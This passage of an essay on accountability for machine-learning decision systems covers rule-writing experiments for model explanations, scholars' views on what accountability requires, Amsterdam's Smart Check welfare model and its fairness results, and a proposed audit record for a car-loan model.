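The second lender's notice appears to comply, which is generally a problem with rules about explanations. In the summer of 2023, Nahar and colleagues ran a ten-week experiment to see whether they could write better rules. Each week, a sociology undergraduate drafted a policy, and a computer science undergraduate tried to comply with it for models that predicted, for example, heart disease or loan defaults. A doctoral student and a professor advised each of them. The computer science student often also tried to satisfy the policy's wording with an obviously bad model or explanation.

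She succeeded early on with a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which she had trained on unbalanced data to make its predictions biased. Her explanation said that sepsis is more common in older people, so age counts heavily in the model's predictions above 50 and is unimportant below. The policy team sensed that something was wrong, and its questions helped expose the bias. Nahar and colleagues found that both sides could recognise a bad explanation within the first week, long before they agreed on what a good one would contain. They suggest that regulators may be able to do the same. Regulators might catch crude evasions this way, but nobody could tell from the second lender's notice that anything was wrong with it.

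Both vague and precise requirements caused problems. One early draft required the "confidence" of each output, and the engineers asked whether that meant the model's own probability, the reliability of the explanation or something else. The next draft referred to industry best practices, but none existed. Another limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type to keep them short and readable. The engineers could not fit enough into that space, and the limit also ruled out graphs. After the team dropped it, the explanations became longer but easier to understand. An earlier demand for "concise, precise, and non-technical" information had left the engineers unsure what counted as too technical. The Court of Justice's call for concise and intelligible explanations could leave a company with the same doubt.

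In the sixth week, the team realised that it had been asking for the wrong evidence. Accuracy figures and SHAP plots show what a developer has produced, but only a study with people can show whether a patient or borrower understands it. In the final draft, which was much more specific than the first, the team asked for language at an eighth-grade reading level, examples of proper use and misuse, an explanation of each individual decision, and information for people who are affected by a decision but never use the system. It did not require proof that the explanations worked, an omission that Nahar and colleagues acknowledge.

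The draft also accepts a SHAP plot or a similar method as an explanation without setting a minimum fidelity, so a well-written version of the second lender's notice could have met its requirements. A study with applicants would not have closed this gap, because they could understand the false reason perfectly. The same risk appears in the policy team's preference for an explanation of heart disease that included cholesterol over one that gave only age and sex. The team preferred it because patients can do something about cholesterol, which is a good reason to want such an explanation but not evidence that the model relied on cholesterol.

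Nahar and colleagues conclude that a small mixed team can write workable rules in about two months. Their evidence is limited because the team judged its own drafts, used public data sets and never tried a draft on a company with money at stake. They do not recommend a single policy, and they present their observations as hypotheses for others to test. A rule for refusal notices could fill the gap in the final draft by requiring two kinds of evidence. The lender would change each stated reason in the model that made the decision and record how the predicted risk changes. It would also ask a sample of applicants what they would do differently after reading the notice.

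## What accountability needs beyond an explanation of the model

A refusal notice could be true of the model and clear to applicants while the lending system behind it still treats people badly. Accountability requires those who build and run a system to justify it, let others check it and answer for its effects. Several critics argue that neither a constrained model nor a surrogate can provide that. The lender that chose an additive model for its 20,000 car loan applications a year is a good test of their claim, because its staff can read all 25 of the model's curves and every reason the lender gives comes from the model that made the decision.

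### What the curves leave out

The curves show how each feature changes the predicted risk of default, but someone had to decide what counts as a default. Suppose the lender counted every borrower who ever fell 90 days behind as having defaulted, and 300 of 1,000 such borrowers later repaid everything, with late fees (the figures are again invented). If the lender mainly wants to avoid losing money, the model predicts the wrong thing, and reading the curves won't reveal it. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg gives a similar example from the courts in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019). A judge deciding on bail may want to know whether the defendant would commit a serious crime, while the available data record arrests for any crime. Developers often accept such a substitute because it has already been recorded for many people.

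Errors in the data can be just as hard to see. If the lender's old software recorded some payments as late because they arrived on a weekend, the curve for missed payments would rise less steeply than it should. It would still rise, as everyone expects, so nobody would have a reason to question it.

The lender refuses applicants whose risk is above 20%, a cut-off that the model's curves don't show. Lowering it to 15% might add 1,200 refusals a year without changing the curves.

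Loan officers can also overrule the model. Suppose it recommends refusing 1,000 applicants from one group and 4,000 from the rest, and officers approve 20 of the 1,000 but 400 of the 4,000. They have overruled 2% of the recommended refusals for the group and 10% for everyone else. An explanation of the model can't show this difference, because the model didn't cause it.

Two years later, unemployment has risen, and 16% of applicants with a predicted risk of 10% now default. The curves have not changed, and each explanation still describes the calculation correctly, but the calculation now underestimates these applicants' risk.

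Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in March, retrains the model in May and receives her complaint in June. The retrained model's curves don't explain the March decision. Unless the lender kept the old model and the data it had on her at the time, nobody can check what happened. Even if she gets an explanation, and it cites a payment wrongly recorded as missed, it helps her only if someone at the lender has the authority to correct the record and assess her again.

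A surrogate for a black box would leave all these gaps and add its own errors.

### Who made the choices, and for whom they should explain them

Kroll thinks the reasons for a design matter more than an account of its mechanism. He holds responsible the people who chose a purpose, made assumptions and judged the system fit for use. He wants to know who set the requirements, and whether a different design would have avoided a bad outcome. He also wants evidence that the system meets its requirements in practice. People outside the organisation may never see the design documents, but they can still learn a good deal by measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes.

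On this view, a company can't excuse itself by saying that nobody understands its model. It chose to use the model, and Kroll calls it malpractice to do so without grounds for believing that the model would work. The law likewise holds doctors to a standard of care, even though they can't foresee the result of every treatment. The comparison has limited use, because medicine has had a long time to work out what careful practice is. Kroll acknowledged in 2018 that almost nobody had explored what sufficiently responsible behaviour would mean for software.

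He also objects that a right to individual explanations does nothing about effects on groups. Suppose a lender finds it has underrated a minority group and raises all their scores. If the members who would repay don't resemble the majority borrowers the model learned from, the extra loans may go to people who can't repay. Defaults would then rise and leave the group worse off. The explanation of each loan could be accurate, but someone would have to track the whole group after the change to see the harm.

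Strandburg is concerned with explanations inside the organisation. When an organisation decides thousands of cases, usually some people set the goals, others write the criteria and others apply them. At the lender, these might be the board, the risk team with its data scientists, and the loan officers. Each group depends on explanations from the others. A court can apply a legal limit on blood alcohol without knowing the reason for that limit, but a judge can't sensibly depart from a recommended sentence without knowing which factors already went into the recommendation. The same applies to a loan officer who is allowed to overrule a risk score. If he doesn't know that the score already reflects a short job history, he may count that history against the applicant twice.

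Most of what Strandburg wants explained is available even for a black box:

- which parts of the decision the organisation has automated, and which it has left to staff;
- what the automated part is supposed to assess;
- which recorded outcome stands in for that;
- which features the model uses; and
- how staff should combine its output with their own judgement.

Strandburg would add a record of how the developers chose the training data and tested the model. Having to write down their reasons tends to make people more careful, but only if they expect someone to read them. Outside vendors often weaken that incentive with confidentiality agreements, which can keep the information even from the agency that bought the model. She would not let organisations sign agreements that cover this information.

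In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) treat explanation as one of three tools for holding AI systems accountable. They found that society tends to demand an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, there is reason to suspect an error, and knowing about the error would be useful. Explanation suits problems whose goals nobody can fully state in advance or whose inputs may be wrong.

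The second tool is evidence from outcomes, which can show that a loan system approves men more often than otherwise similar women, but can't settle whether one particular refusal was wrong. In some areas of law, it is enough that harm occurred. An American injured by a badly designed product can claim damages without learning how the manufacturer reached its design.

The third tool is a theoretical guarantee, such as the proofs behind encryption. It is the most reliable of the three, but it works only for problems that people can state exactly, and most problems can't be stated that way. The lender can use one small guarantee, a monotonic constraint on missed payments, but this doesn't ensure that the predicted risk is correct.

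To use outcomes as evidence of whether its model disadvantages a racial group, the lender has to know which applicants belong to that group. Leaving race out of the data doesn't help, because a model can reconstruct race from other features. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want the law to let developers collect data on such characteristics, but only to check the system.

### What people do with a clear model

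If a loan officer is supposed to catch a model's mistakes, it matters whether seeing how the model works helps. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models they saw all made the same predictions and differed only in the number of input features and whether participants could see the model's workings.

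People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see the model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects readable models alone to make human oversight work. A screen with 25 contributions may distract an officer from an absurd total. Kroll also warns that a system supplies explanations for its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and that people already tend to believe a machine's output.

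But the experiments varied what people saw, not how the developers built the model. A lender could use an additive model and show loan officers each feature's contribution only after they have formed their own view of the application, although it would have to test whether that helps. The participants also judged individual predictions, whereas the doctors who noticed the asthma effect inspected the whole model before anyone used it.

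### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam tested a readable model, Smart Check, on real welfare applicants to predict which applications needed investigation. An investigation could lead to demands for bank statements or an unannounced home visit. Smart Check was an EBM, so it was additive like the lender's model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it had 15 features and flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. The features did not include gender, nationality or age.

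The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The city also consulted outside experts, tested for bias and disclosed several versions of the model to journalists. Few public bodies have been so open about such a system.

The early tests showed how little the curves could settle about fairness. The table gives results for the first model.

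| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By three of these measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. By the last, it treated Dutch applicants worse, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. A model that wrongly flags anyone can't equalise all four measures if the groups differ in the share of members who need investigating. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a defensible choice about values, but someone reading the model would not find it there.

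The city then gave some training cases more weight than others until the two groups had nearly equal shares of wrongful flags. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications over a few months in 2023, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports could not say why, but with so few applications, chance may explain part of these differences.

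The sources disagree about how well the model performed. The Pulitzer Center account says that it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, says that it appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both claims are hard to check because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two.

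Lighthouse Reports thinks that the cut-off was too low, and the training data may explain why. More than half of the past investigations were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. As a rough calculation, if the shares were exactly 50% and 7%, 7% of applications really needed investigation, and nothing else differed, the model's odds would be about 13 times too high for everyone. An applicant who scored 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance of really needing investigation. In an additive model, the whole error is in the constant, so an expert could have checked all the curves and found nothing wrong.

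The alderman in charge stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The city went back to using caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. One of the model's developers said, with some justification, that this was "a bit like no decision".

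The design included human review from the start. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, after the model flags an application, one employee checks whether the case is worth investigating, a second investigates, and a third makes the final decision. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the model too much. These steps could prevent a wrongful rejection, but someone who faces a needless investigation has already suffered the harm the city wanted to avoid. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists as an advantage that it judges applications better than staff do.

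The case shows that a readable model can fail for reasons that reading it doesn't reveal. The city built no black-box model for comparison, so we can't conclude that readability was useless.

### Why readability still helps

Defenders of constrained models can accept most of this but argue that oversight is easier when the overseers can read the model. Strandburg supports them on one important point. Her example is the asthma effect, which the developers could in principle have foreseen but noticed only when they read the model. She concludes that a list of features, a description of the data and test results can be enough to hold people responsible for their choices, but are a poor way to discover how a rule will fail in unusual cases.

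Surrogates sometimes help in the same way. Strandburg cites a test by Ribeiro and colleagues in which a model had learned to distinguish wolves from dogs by detecting snow, because nearly all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Most people who saw the surrogate's explanations realised this.

Monitoring outcomes would eventually expose some of these faults, but only after they had hurt someone. In lending, it may not expose them at all. If the model wrongly treats a short job history as a serious risk, the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused because of that error. An expert who reads the model's curve for job history could question it straight away.

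A readable model also gives people something specific to dispute. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected to the use of year of birth, and the developers removed it. The council needed only a list of features to make that objection, and a city could publish such a list for a black box too. With an additive model, an applicant can also see how much one fact counted against her, which a list of features would not show.

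The council's main objection was that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone's personal data was disproportionate and the city should stop. The developers could not have answered this by explaining the model better, because the council objected to using a model at all.

### A record for the loan system

Kroll's remedy comes from engineering. Aircraft designers begin with a property that must always hold, for example that moving a control moves the matching part of the wing. They derive requirements from this property, such as a second motor in case the first fails, and test the finished aircraft against those requirements. For critical systems they also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. A lender could begin with the property that it never refuses applicants because of a fact they have had no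 chance to correct. It would then have to tell applicants which facts counted, keep those facts on file and reassess anyone whose facts were wrong.

A record for the car loan system might contain the following entries, again with invented figures.

| Part of the record | Example entry | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Predict whether the loan will lose money within three years. Refuse above 20% risk. The board rejected "ever 90 days late" as the target because many such borrowers repay. | A target or cut-off that nobody deliberately chose |
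| Validation | On 6,000 loans from the latest year, the model predicted 8.0% defaults and 8.3% occurred. The largest gap in any group was 1.1 points. Staff compared 200 records with the original documents. | Data errors, and poor predictions for one group |
| Decision log | For each application: the data used, the model version, the risk, each term's contribution, the officer's decision and the reason for any override. | Uneven overrides, and decisions that nobody can reconstruct |
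| Monitoring | Compare predicted and actual defaults every quarter, by group. Approve 200 applicants a year from just above the cut-off as a test. | Drift, faulty updates, and errors about refused applicants |
| Appeal | Someone who did not handle the application replies within 14 days and can change the decision. | Wrong facts about one person, and circumstances the model ignores |
| Independent audit | An outside auditor selects 500 logged decisions each year, reruns them and interviews staff. | Gaps in the record, and faults the lender would rather not find |

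The log has to include the model version because an explanation is only true of the version that made the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a computer keeps no record of its reasons unless its designers arranged for one, whereas a doctor can usually recall later why she made a diagnosis. The lender must therefore decide what to log before the first application. It can check the log by rerunning old decisions. If an application from March now gets a different risk from the same data and model version, something is wrong with the record or the software. Kroll regards such failures as poor engineering, since developers can make even a program that uses random numbers repeat its results exactly. When Amsterdam reran its analyses for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases.

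Monitoring has to allow for chance. Of 500 borrowers with a predicted risk of 10%, about 50 should default, but chance could easily produce anything from 37 to 63. If 80 default, the model is underestimating the risk. Defaults may take a year or more to appear, so the lender should also monitor applications. If the share of applicants with new accounts jumps from 10% to 25% in a month, either the applicants have changed or the data supplier has changed how it records accounts.

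The 200 test loans are the only part of monitoring that produces evidence about people the lender would normally refuse. They can cost little. Suppose these applicants have an average predicted risk of 22%, each default loses $4,000 and each repaid loan earns $1,000. If the prediction is right, 44 borrowers default and the lender loses $20,000. If only 26 default, the lender earns $70,000 and learns that it has been refusing people it should have accepted. It should choose the 200 at random, because if loan officers picked the applicants they liked, a low default rate might only show that the officers chose well.

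Appeals catch mistakes about individuals that averages don't reveal. They also help locate faults in the data. If a lender corrects 60 decisions after appeals in a year and 30 of them involve payments misreported by the same bank, it should check every record from that bank. A small number of appeals is weak evidence that the system works, since many people don't know they can appeal or don't expect it to help.

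The lender needs an outside audit because it writes every other part of the record itself. An auditor who can only send queries to the model may find odd behaviour but can't learn who approved the target or why officers overrule the model. In Amsterdam, journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on its own data and returned only totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. Outsiders sometimes find what an organisation has missed or ignored. As Computer Weekly reports in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a model for detecting benefit fraud after journalists investigated it and the data protection authority intervened.

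All this takes staff and money, and a small lender may have no data scientist. Strandburg suggests that small public bodies share experts, and that advocacy groups do the same so they can understand what they receive. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also warn against asking for more than the stakes justify; for example, nobody needs an explanation of how a toaster determines that bread is ready.

Kroll warns that information about a system doesn't lead to accountability if the authorities who could act on it fail to do so. The lender's record should therefore name the person who must suspend the model if, for example, actual defaults exceed predictions by more than three percentage points for two quarters in a row. Amsterdam set a condition about discrimination for its pilot and had an official with the power to enforce it. He stopped the pilot when it could not meet the condition, although the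 project team wanted another year.
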